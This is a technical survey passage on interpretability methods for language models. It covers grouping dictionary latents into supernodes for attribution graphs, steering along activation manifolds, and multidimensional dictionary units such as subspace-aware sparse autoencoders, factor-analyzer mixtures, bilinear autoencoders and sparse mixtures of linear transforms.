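Analysts need to group latents because a single latent often doesn't recur on similar prompts. In Ameisen and colleagues' "during" test, for example, no latent was active on all twelve prompts. Each latent may represent a different context in which "during" is likely. A smaller dictionary would have more general latents but would capture less of the computation. Grouping latents into supernodes helps only partly, because the members change from prompt to prompt and the analyst has to decide each time whether two groups are the same.

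Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this problem on a larger scale, with six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They then counted how many of these units also appeared in at least half of the task's other examples. They also compared the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit with the loss from removing other tasks' circuits:

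| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large units recur across examples but differ little between tasks, while neurons are specific to a task but rarely recur. Li and Subramani also tested SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, which were about as task-specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more consistently. The "during" problem is therefore not limited to one word or to Haiku.

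However, recurrence can be low even when a model works the same way on every example. In the earlier example of two circles, each of the twelve source latents is active for one sixth of the positions. If all positions are equally common, each latent appears in fewer than half of the examples, so the recurrence score is zero even though the model applies the same rotation every time. Treating the twelve latents as one unit would raise the score to 100%.

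Noise in the attribution scores may also contribute. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to find neuron circuits for the same task, and the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means identical. They did not test CLTs or groups of latents, so nobody knows whether grouping would make circuits consistent while keeping them specific.

### Grouping with a language model

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu use GPT-5 mini to sort latents into groups. The model first describes each latent, using five text examples and the tokens the latent promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential latents, assigns the remaining latents in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one with about 585.

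They compared the results with human supernodes on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using two tests. In both, a language model sees a description of a supernode. It has to pick the one member from ten latent descriptions, or the five texts that activate a member from ten texts:

| Grouping | Correct member | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
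| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The test with latent descriptions favours GPT-5 mini because it formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions. The test with texts is fairer and shows almost no difference between human and automatic groups.

Both tests measure how well the members of a group match one description. Patel and colleagues tested whether the groups matter to the model, using 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". For this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can answer "Austin". The pipeline found a supernode for the unstated state or country on 97 prompts. It missed relevant latents on two others, and the pruned graph for the last contained none. Switching these supernodes off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. This is good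 evidence that the groups matter for the answer, but the test covered separate items such as states, not positions on a curve.

Addition was a much harder test. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers, and a language model judged what each supernode's name described. Only 12 of the 1,885 names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% referred to surface tokens such as particular digits, and 29% to the output of a number. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% for picking the correct member and 70% for picking the correct texts. A group can therefore score high without revealing anything about how the model adds. The pipeline also ignores each latent's layer and token position and how the latents influence one another, which an analyst would need to know to recognize a lookup table.

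Two of the 15 human-annotated prompts ask, in French and Spanish, for the season after spring, and seasons form a natural cycle. On one of these prompts, the human annotators formed a general group for seasons and times of the year, which identifies the variable but not its value. GPT-5 mini formed a narrower group called "say summer", which identifies only the value. A node that recorded a position among the seasons could show both. Patel and colleagues did not examine whether the latents in either group lie on a circle.

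### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group latents by their behaviour on a few related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes about them, with similar wording. The method records where each latent peaks on these probes and how widely it fires. Fixed thresholds then assign one of four roles:

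- the latent detects one particular word;
- it detects a family of related words;
- it fires diffusely and seems to represent a relation;
- it promotes a particular word that comes next.

Latents with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

The probes help because one prompt can be misleading. On the Dallas prompt, one latent in Gemma 2 2B peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it also peaks on "the" and "as", and these positions all come right before "capital". The method therefore names it "Say (capital)".

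For the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 CLT latents in eight supernodes. The resulting subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt, with 21 latents in five supernodes, had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The method's higher scores are unsurprising because its groups contain about 22 times as many latents.

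A causal test gives a better comparison. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one entity, such as a state, and amplified those for another to see whether the model's answer changed accordingly. An answer counted if it contained the first token of the new target. As a control, they used the same number of latents from the same layers, chosen at random from outside the relevant supernodes:

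| Answer the model has to give | Pairs | Successful swaps, supernodes | Successful swaps, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the most influential latents regardless of their group worked for only 4.2% of the state pairs, so the success of the supernodes doesn't come just from their influence. But the percentages are generous, because each pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes works, and because Birardi and Paulo searched for a suitable amplification whenever the default factor of 20 failed. Using all the relevant supernodes together was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs.

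In 49 swaps with Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes succeeded 40 times and the human ones 38 times. Both versions used automatic supernodes for the original state, so the test compares only the supernodes for Dallas, Texas and Austin. A difference of two swaps is too small to favour either method, but the human supernodes used far fewer latents.

All four prompt sets concern facts that take two steps to recall, and none was chosen to test a manifold. The method would probably not recover one, because it merges only latents with the same name. A latent that peaks on "Wednesday" and one that peaks on "Thursday" would go into different supernodes, even if both belong to the same circle.

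### Groups with a shared role and groups that tile a variable

These methods look for latents with a shared role on a prompt, such as the three latents that all supply the initial D of "Digital". Latents that tile a variable, such as Haiku's ten latents for the character count, form a different kind of group:

| | Shared role | Tiling |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on one prompt | Most or all members | A few neighbouring members |
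| Effect on a later latent | Usually the same sign | Sign depends on the member |
| Differences between members | Irrelevant to the prompt | Encode the value |
| Information the node needs | A strength | A strength and a position |

The usual criteria for supernodes would break up a tiling. In the two-circle example, the target latent at 120° has positive weights from five source latents, negative weights from five and zero weights from two. An analyst who wants all members of a supernode to push later nodes in the same direction would group only the five with positive weights. For the target at 300°, the analyst would instead group the five whose weights to the 120° target are negative.

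An ordinary attribution graph also leaves out most of a tiling, because it contains only active latents. An analyst can group active latents with a shared role after drawing the graph, but has to identify a tiling from many prompts first.

### What a node for a tiled variable has to record

To build a vector-valued node for a tiling, an analyst must first identify the latents in it. One way is to use firing statistics, for example with the Ising grouping that Bhalla and colleagues applied to SAEs. The analyst can then compute the latents' coordinates and the node's edges from the dictionary's weights and activations.

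Let $D_i$ be the decoders of latent $i$ for all later layers, stacked into one long vector. The analyst records the group's output, $\sum_i a_i D_i$, on many tokens and finds the $k$ perpendicular directions that best reconstruct these vectors. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ hold those directions, the coordinates of latent $i$ and the position of the node are

$$c_i = Q^{\top} D_i, \qquad x = \sum_i a_i c_i.$$

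Stacking the decoders makes the coordinates apply to every layer at once, as a vector-valued node in a CLT requires.

For the edge to an ordinary latent $t$, let $b_t$ be the stacked vector that converts a decoder into an edge weight, so that $w_{i\to t} = D_i^{\top} b_t$. The node's contribution to $t$ is then

$$g_t^{\top} x, \qquad g_t = Q^{\top} b_t,$$

and an edge to another tiling uses a matrix in place of $g_t$. Anything the members write outside these $k$ directions can go into a separate leftover node, so that the edges still add up exactly. This also preserves the contribution of latents that respond to a second variable, such as the count latents that depend on line width.

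This construction lets us check the grouping. If the members share a low-dimensional variable, $g_t^{\top} c_i$ should be close to the original weight $w_{i\to t}$ for every member. With twelve latents on a circle, two numbers have to reproduce twelve weights, and a random collection of latents would be unlikely to pass this check. With ten count latents in six dimensions, six numbers have to reproduce ten weights, so the check is much weaker.

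No published attribution graph appears to contain such a node. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built graphs that are similar in some respects. They selected SAE latents related to biology and linked those that fire in the same parts of a textbook. In a second graph, they used a transcoder to connect latents in one layer with latents in the next, and merged related latents into supernodes to make the graph readable. However, their groups are topics without coordinates, and the second graph covers only one step between two layers instead of tracing an output back to the prompt.

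Their way of counting could still help to find tilings. For latents $a$ and $b$, it divides the number of passages in which both fire by the number in which at least one does:

$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa}+C_{bb}-C_{ab}}.$$

Winnicki and colleagues calculate this for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Latents for Monday and Thursday may never fire on the same token, but they could easily fire in the same paragraph. Counting over paragraphs would link them directly, although it might also link both to latents about meetings. The low-dimensional check on the edge weights could help remove these unrelated latents.

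### What suppression does to a position

To test a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activations of all its members by a factor $M$. They calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold these outputs fixed, and let the rest of the model run. For suppression they usually set $M = -1$ instead of 0, because they suspect that the latents capture only part of the mechanism. The factor needed for a clear effect varies. In the acronym example, suppressing a supernode with a single "say _A" latent had little effect at −1 but a clear one at −5.

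Multiplying the activation of a "basketball" latent by −1 pushes the activation vector in a direction that the latent can never produce by itself, so it is reasonable to call this suppression. For a group of latents that tiles a circle centred on the origin, multiplying every activation by −1 moves the group's position from $x$ to $-x$, the opposite point on the circle. If the months were in order around the circle, this would replace January with July instead of removing it.

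The actual result depends on how much of the variable the group carries. Suppose the model represents the value by a vector $p$, the latents in the group supply a share $s$ of it, and error terms or other latents supply the rest in the same direction. After the intervention, the vector is

$$p' = (1 - s + sM)\,p.$$

With $M=-1$, this equals $(1-2s)\,p$. If the group carries half of the variable, the intervention removes it exactly. At 80%, the result is the opposite value at 60% of the original strength, and at 30%, the original value remains at 40% strength. The same experiment can therefore delete, weaken or replace a value depending on $s$, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

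This affects how to read the addition experiments, in which flipping the signs of Haiku's "_6" latents made it answer 98 to 36+59. If those latents tiled a centred circle of final digits, the flip would turn 6 into 1, and the answer should end in 0. The result doesn't look like a clean flip, but it doesn't rule out a circle, because the latents may carry only part of the information about the digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also has circles with other periods, on which a sign flip would point to conflicting digits.

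On a curve that isn't a circle centred on the origin, multiplying a point by −1 can produce one that corresponds to no value of the variable. In the five-dimensional example of ringing, the similarity between two points on the curve never falls below −0.25, but a vector and its negative have a similarity of −1, so the negative of any point on the curve lies off it. An unusual output after such an intervention could come from this invalid position rather than from the loss of the variable.

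Setting the group's position to its average over all values of the variable would remove the value more cleanly, provided the group carries most of the variable. This average is zero if the circle is centred on the origin, and otherwise it keeps the part that all values share.

### Moving a value along its manifold

Multiplying a group's activations by one factor can't change Wednesday into Thursday, because the latents that are active only for Thursday have an activation of zero and stay at zero. Testing whether the model uses the position on the manifold requires moving $x$ along the manifold to $x'$ and writing the change, $Q(x' - x)$, to the later layers.

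In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested such movements directly in a model's activations. They used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and computed the average activation, or centroid, for each value. For every pair of values, they moved from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a manifold fitted to the activations. At each step, they recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers.

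These probabilities also trace a curve as the value changes. Steering along the activation manifold produced outputs close to this curve, while steering in a straight line produced outputs far from it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* describes how Wurgaft and colleagues measure the difference. If $\gamma(t)$ is the output distribution at a point $t$ of the path and $\mathcal{M}_y$ is the curve of normal outputs, the measure is

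$$E(\gamma) = \int_0^1 d\bigl(\gamma(t),\,\mathcal{M}_y\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the output and the curve. A low value means that the model keeps giving plausible answers along the whole path.

A straight path does worse because it cuts inside the circle, which shortens the vector. Tuesday and Friday are three days apart, or about 154° on a circle of seven days. Halfway along the straight line between them, the vector points between Wednesday and Thursday but has only 22% of its original length, so the model receives a weak signal for the middle of the week instead of a clear one. Reducing $M$ from 1 to −1 is an extreme case, because it moves the point straight through the centre to the opposite side.

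Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They started with a path along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path coincided with the one along the activation manifold. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with straight lines, because the search did not assume that the activations follow the fitted manifold.

Experiments on weekdays alone can't show that steering needs a detailed manifold. On a centred circle, rescaling each point of the straight path to its original length would put it back on the circle, so a simple correction for length might work as well. More complicated curves would be a better test. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a curve fitted to activations as the mean of a number distribution varies from 300 to 700. Following the curve kept the predictions closer to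 the intended distributions than steering in a straight line, which moved them far outside.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied curvature directly in artificial activations. Straight-line steering failed once the curvature exceeded about 8 on a scale from 0.1 to 20, and stronger steering made the problem worse. This supports the geometric explanation, but the test only measured how far points moved from an artificial surface and didn't examine changes in a language model's outputs.

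None of this steering acts on groups of latents in an attribution graph. Wurgaft and colleagues also knew the value in every question before they fitted the manifold, whereas an analyst with an unfamiliar group of latents would not. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) partly removes this limitation by using an autoencoder to learn the activation manifold without labels. But it still compares the outputs with a curve through the average answers, so for an unknown variable, an analyst would first have to work out which change in the output to expect.

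## Dictionaries trained with multidimensional units

Researchers group latents after training to reassemble multidimensional features that training split across them. A dictionary could avoid this split if each unit covered a whole subspace and recorded a position within it. Several research groups have built such dictionaries since 2025, but they disagree about what the unit should be.

### Sparsity over blocks instead of single latents

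In June 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi introduced Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) to address the incentive described earlier, where a penalty on total activation favors adding latents to a subspace the dictionary already spans. This incentive grows with the feature's dimension $d$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the reconstruction can fall short by $\lambda$ along each of $d$ perpendicular latents, leaving an error of length $\lambda\sqrt d$ that an extra latent can reduce.

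SASA removes this incentive by applying sparsity to blocks of latents. Block $k$ computes $r$ coordinates, $p_k = E_k h$, and a gate keeps only the $s$ blocks with the largest norms:

$$a_k = \begin{cases} p_k & \text{if } \|p_k\| \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \hat h = \sum_k D_k a_k.$$

Sparsity is counted by block, so an active block can use all its coordinates, and these can be negative. Two coordinates are therefore enough to represent a full circle around the origin, which takes at least three latents in an ordinary SAE. If the encoder doesn't distort the circle, all its points have the same norm, so the gate responds equally to them.

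Some features need fewer dimensions than a block provides, so the training loss includes a second penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2 + \lambda_{\dim}\sum_k \|D_kE_k\|_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the block transmits each of several perpendicular directions. The penalty shrinks directions that contribute little to the reconstruction, so a block with six coordinates may end up using only two.

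### The recovery guarantee

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this loss favours one block per feature in an idealized case. The inputs contain a single feature and are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in that feature's $d$-dimensional subspace. Only one block may be active at a time, each block has at least $d$ coordinates, and $\lambda_{\dim}$ is below $t^2/d$. Under these conditions, every solution that minimizes the loss sends almost all inputs to the same block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.

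For example, on a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, a single block can reach a loss of 0.19 by reconstructing the circle at 90% of its true size. If two blocks each handled two opposite quarters of the circle, the loss would be at least 0.33, because the penalty would apply to both blocks.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether training finds this solution, or what happens when activations contain several features and the encoder has to select the right blocks despite interference. It also requires the feature to fill a whole sphere, so it applies to an evenly covered circle but not to Haiku's character count.

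### Tests on synthetic features

Dalili and Mahdavi first compared SASA with a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, on synthetic data with 256 known features. Each input combined four features in a 768-dimensional space. They counted how many latents or blocks it took to represent a feature:

| Feature dimension | TopK latents, 64 active | TopK latents, 32 active | SASA blocks, 32 coordinates active |
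|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 2.1 |

These SASA blocks had eight coordinates each, so a 16-dimensional feature needed at least two of them. Ordinary SAEs split features modestly in most of this experiment. The counts in the TopK columns are mostly close to twice the feature's dimension, the number at which Michaud and colleagues saw their SAEs stop improving. The count jumps to 647 latents only when the sparsity limit is too tight for the largest features. The explained variance of these features then falls from 92.6% to 47.1%, compared with 83.0% for SASA.

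### Tests on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The main comparison on a language model used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SASA had 4,096 blocks of width 6, with 20 active per token, which gives 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active coordinates. Three kinds of ordinary SAE (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) had the same totals.

Several of the tests measure absorption, in which the latents that usually represent a feature are inactive and other latents represent it instead. In an attribution graph, absorption would make an expected node disappear.

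| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of a word's first letter | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption of concept families, such as weekdays | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The test of family members is the most relevant to vector-valued nodes. Dalili and Mahdavi selected either one SASA block or up to six SAE latents that detect a family, and trained a classifier to identify the member from their activations. A good score means that the unit that detects weekdays also encodes which weekday it is. SASA's lead of 17 points shrinks to 8 when each method may use 24 coordinates, so ordinary SAEs contain much of the missing information but spread it over more latents.

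The absorption results are harder to interpret. For concept families, the test scores a whole six-coordinate SASA block but only single latents in the other SAEs. The size of SASA's advantage also depends on sparsity. With 60 active coordinates, family absorption was 5.5% for SASA and 32.0% for the best alternative. In dictionaries twice as wide, with 240 active coordinates, the figures were 58.1% and 58.6%.

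In Mistral 7B, two SASA blocks accounted for 67% of the activity of the eight blocks selected for month names. Activity was much less concentrated in the SAE for the same model. The average positions of the twelve months in the dominant block formed a ring in calendar order. A similar picture for GPT-2 is weaker evidence, because Dalili and Mahdavi fitted the projection to place the months evenly on a circle.

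They also intervened on Mistral 7B with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday block's subspace at "Monday" lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing other subspaces of the same size had little effect. When an unrelated noun replaced the weekday in the prompt, adding the block's average output at double strength raised this probability from 5.0% to 80.1%. Months gave similar results.

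These interventions show that the block influences whether Mistral names a weekday, but they do not test whether it also influences which one. One test would be to move the block's coordinates from Monday to Tuesday and check whether the predicted next word changes accordingly. Dalili and Mahdavi changed calendar predictions by moving activations around a circle, but they described the circle using PCA of the activations rather than a SASA block.

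### Regions with a centre and local directions

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. The method is much older than language models. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes how such mixtures approximate a curved surface with flat pieces.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained MFAs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. An activation in region $k$ has the form

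$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, $z$ is the position relative to it and $\epsilon$ is noise. The region might represent words about films, for example, and the position might separate television series from spy thrillers.

The position within a component can affect what a model does. On a multiple-choice task, Shafran and colleagues looked for the variable Gemma uses to point to the correct answer. Interventions on MFA components scored 80.2%, compared with 64.9% for SAE latents and 92.0% for the best supervised method. Using only the components' centres lowered the MFA score to 39%. But the centres alone were enough for a city's country, continent or language.

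An MFA is a poor fit for an attribution graph because it assigns each whole activation to a region. A token in the middle of a wrapped line may involve a weekday, a character count and a topic, and the MFA would tend to combine all three in one node. SASA represents an activation as a sum, so it could give each its own block.

An MFA can also tile a concept on a larger scale, with several neighbouring regions sharing a theme. Shafran and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions and found that 61% had at least one neighbour with the same theme. Emotions, for instance, covered several regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise.

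### Quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, proposed latents that compute a quadratic function of the activation. In a later version, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, let each latent combine several directions $v_j$ with weights $\lambda_j$:

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j^\top x)^2.$$

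A unit can represent a circle with two equally weighted directions. Its activation $z$ is then proportional to the squared radius, which is the same at every position on the circle, so $z$ measures only strength. To find the position, an analyst has to project the activation vector onto each direction. These directions come from the unit's weights, so finding the plane requires no data.

In every layer tested of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, latents that combine multiple directions reconstructed activations better than latents with one direction. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the combined latents well. But the division into latents was unstable. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while the space they covered together agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. This instability is a serious weakness for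 circuit tracing because an attribution graph needs stable nodes. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

Quadratic latents could help with arithmetic. If $x$ is a sum of contributions from several sources, $z$ contains a product term for each pair of sources. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that addition relies on a trigonometric identity built from such products, so a quadratic latent could express the step that linear edges can't. The graph would then need edges that start from pairs of nodes, similar to the pairs in QK attribution.

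### Linear maps as units

Anthropic has tried making the transformation itself the unit. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with a set of low-rank linear maps, few of which are active at once:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t^\top x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x.$$

The gate $\phi$ determines whether the map $U_tV_t$ is active and how strongly. This design is called a MOLT, and its results were presented as preliminary.

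Lindsey and colleagues developed MOLTs partly because lookup tables seemed an inefficient description of addition. A MOLT could in principle add the final digits of two numbers with ten maps. Each map would be active for one value of the second digit and would rotate the circle for the first digit by that amount. An exact lookup table needs 100 latents. Lindsey and colleagues don't report finding this arrangement in a model.

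They compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At equal sparsity, even the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. They suspect that poor tuning may partly explain why the transcoders stopped improving. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, MOLTs also matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input more closely, partly because a transcoder with $n$ active latents can respond in at most $n$ directions, while a single map in a MOLT can respond in hundreds.

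MOLTs are also the only one of these designs whose developers have used it in attribution graphs. The nodes in those graphs are ordinary SAE latents, and edge labels show which maps transmitted the effect. Some maps performed understandable operations, but others added little, such as a "France" map through which a "France" latent influenced a "Paris" latent. Lindsey and colleagues also found the graphs somewhat more unwieldy than those from transcoders. A curved variable would still occupy several nodes, because each node is a single latent.

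Goodfire announced in 2026 that it was developing architectures for discovering manifolds without labels, but it doesn't appear to have released one. The existing designs compare as follows:

| Design | Unit | Evidence | Used in circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | Block of a few coordinates | Synthetic data, GPT-2, Mistral 7B | No |
| MFA | Region with a centre and ten directions | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | No |
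| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic function | Qwen 3.5 | No |
| MOLT | Linear map of rank 32 to 512 in Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 18-layer model | As labels on edges |

The interventions with SASA and MFAs test whether a unit affects the output, but they don't trace how one unit influences another.

### What a block transcoder would require

No published attribution graph appears to use multidimensional blocks as nodes. Recent extensions to other kinds of model, such as *DifFRACT* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), still have a separate node for each active latent. SASA is the most natural starting point for such a graph, but it reconstructs its own input. A block transcoder would instead have to predict an MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$:

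$$\hat y = \sum_{k:\,\|E_kx\|>\tau} D_kE_k\,x.$$

In a cross-layer version, the nuclear-norm penalty should apply to all of a block's decoders stacked together, so that every layer uses the same small set of coordinates.

Each active block in a block transcoder can be written as a low-rank linear map, so block transcoders are closely related to MOLTs. A block of two to eight dimensions is small enough to display as a node, unlike a map of rank 512. A MOLT's gate depends on the input's projection onto one direction, whereas a block's gate depends on the norm of the block's own coordinates.

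The norm gate helps a block represent a circle but limits how the block can compute with it. The gate can detect that a digit is present but can't distinguish 6 from 9 if both lie at the same distance from the origin. A block transcoder therefore couldn't use ten rotations to add digits unless its blocks also had gates that respond to position. Without them, training would probably produce one-dimensional blocks that act as a lookup table instead.

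To draw a graph, an analyst would hold the set of active blocks fixed, as current methods do with attention patterns. Each block's coordinates are then linear in the residual stream, and the contributions from all sources still add up exactly. A fixed threshold on the norm is preferable to keeping the $s$ largest blocks, because keeping the largest means a block can switch off only because another became stronger. Dalili and Mahdavi use such a threshold when they run SASA on Mistral 7B.

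The edges would be matrices, as in the two-circle example, but calculating them need not take more computation. In the usual procedure, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, one backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one node. A block with six coordinates would need six passes, so SASA's 20 active blocks, which have 120 coordinates in total, would need as many passes as 120 ordinary latents.

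Pruning requires a single number for each edge, and the length of the source's contribution to the target is a reasonable choice. In the earlier pruning example, the small contribution that turns the target makes up 17% of the combined lengths instead of 4%, so ranking by length is less likely to remove it. The existing formula for total influence would work with these lengths, but large contributions that cancel each other would rank too high, as they do in ordinary graphs.

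For connections that hold across prompts, the norm of the matrix could replace the size of a virtual weight. The graph should also show the singular values, because matrices with the same norm can have different effects. A quarter turn has two singular values of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 1.41. A matrix with singular values of 1.41 and 0 has the same norm but flattens the circle into a line, which would destroy much of the information about position.

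Finally, the graph has to display each position readably. It could plot the block's current coordinates next to its average position for each known value, such as each day of the week. If the variable is unknown, it could show text examples with similar coordinates. Dooms and colleagues have built an interactive viewer that plots activations in the main directions of a latent, and Shafran and colleagues had annotators compare an activation's nearest neighbours with distant points in the same region. Either approach could work in a graph, with one label for the block and another for the position.

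### Objections to subspaces as units

A block can find the subspace that contains a curved feature, but not the curve itself. For example, it can find the plane that contains the weekday circle without indicating which points in the plane correspond to real weekdays. For Haiku's character count, it would give six numbers, although one would be enough. This matters little for linear edges, which only need the coordinates. It matters more for interventions, because an analyst needs the curve to avoid moving the activation to a meaningless point. Fitting a curve inside a known block should be easier than first finding the relevant latents among thousands.

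A more serious problem is that one block may combine several features. Block 1473 in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different parts of its subspace. An analyst could call this a single feature for time, but it might be a reducible mixture by Engels and colleagues' definition. The gate counts an active block once however many features it contains, so training may even favour combining features that often occur together. Such combinations could also explain why automatic explanations are less accurate for SASA.

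Researchers could check for such combinations by calculating the separability and mixture indices within each block. Each block has six coordinates, so the search would be much smaller than in the full activation space. Dalili and Mahdavi don't report these measurements. They find that different blocks overlap little, but a block could still contain more than one feature.

The axes inside a block are also arbitrary. Rotating a block's coordinates and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match doesn't change the gate, the reconstruction or the nuclear norm. Shafran and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in MFAs and treat the subspace as the meaningful unit. A graph can also treat the subspace as the unit, because rotation doesn't change the lengths of contributions or the singular values of edges. Labels on individual coordinates would be unreliable. This weakens SASA's result on first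 letters, because Dalili and Mahdavi measured it with individual coordinates. Their results on concept families don't have this problem.

Block width remains difficult to choose. In a test with synthetic features of known dimension, the nuclear-norm penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above 1. Blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed close to 8. The penalty therefore adapts the width only partly, and the extra dimensions could contain noise or parts of other features.

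No single width was best on GPT-2 either. In a smaller dictionary with 30 active coordinates, narrowing the blocks from six dimensions to two reduced the absorption of first letters from 14.9% to 7.7% but increased the absorption of concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Narrow blocks seem to work better for simple features, and wide blocks for families with many members. Lindsey and colleagues got better results in MOLTs by mixing maps of different ranks than by using a single rank. A block transcoder could mix widths in the same way, with many one-dimensional blocks for ordinary features and fewer, wider blocks for curves.
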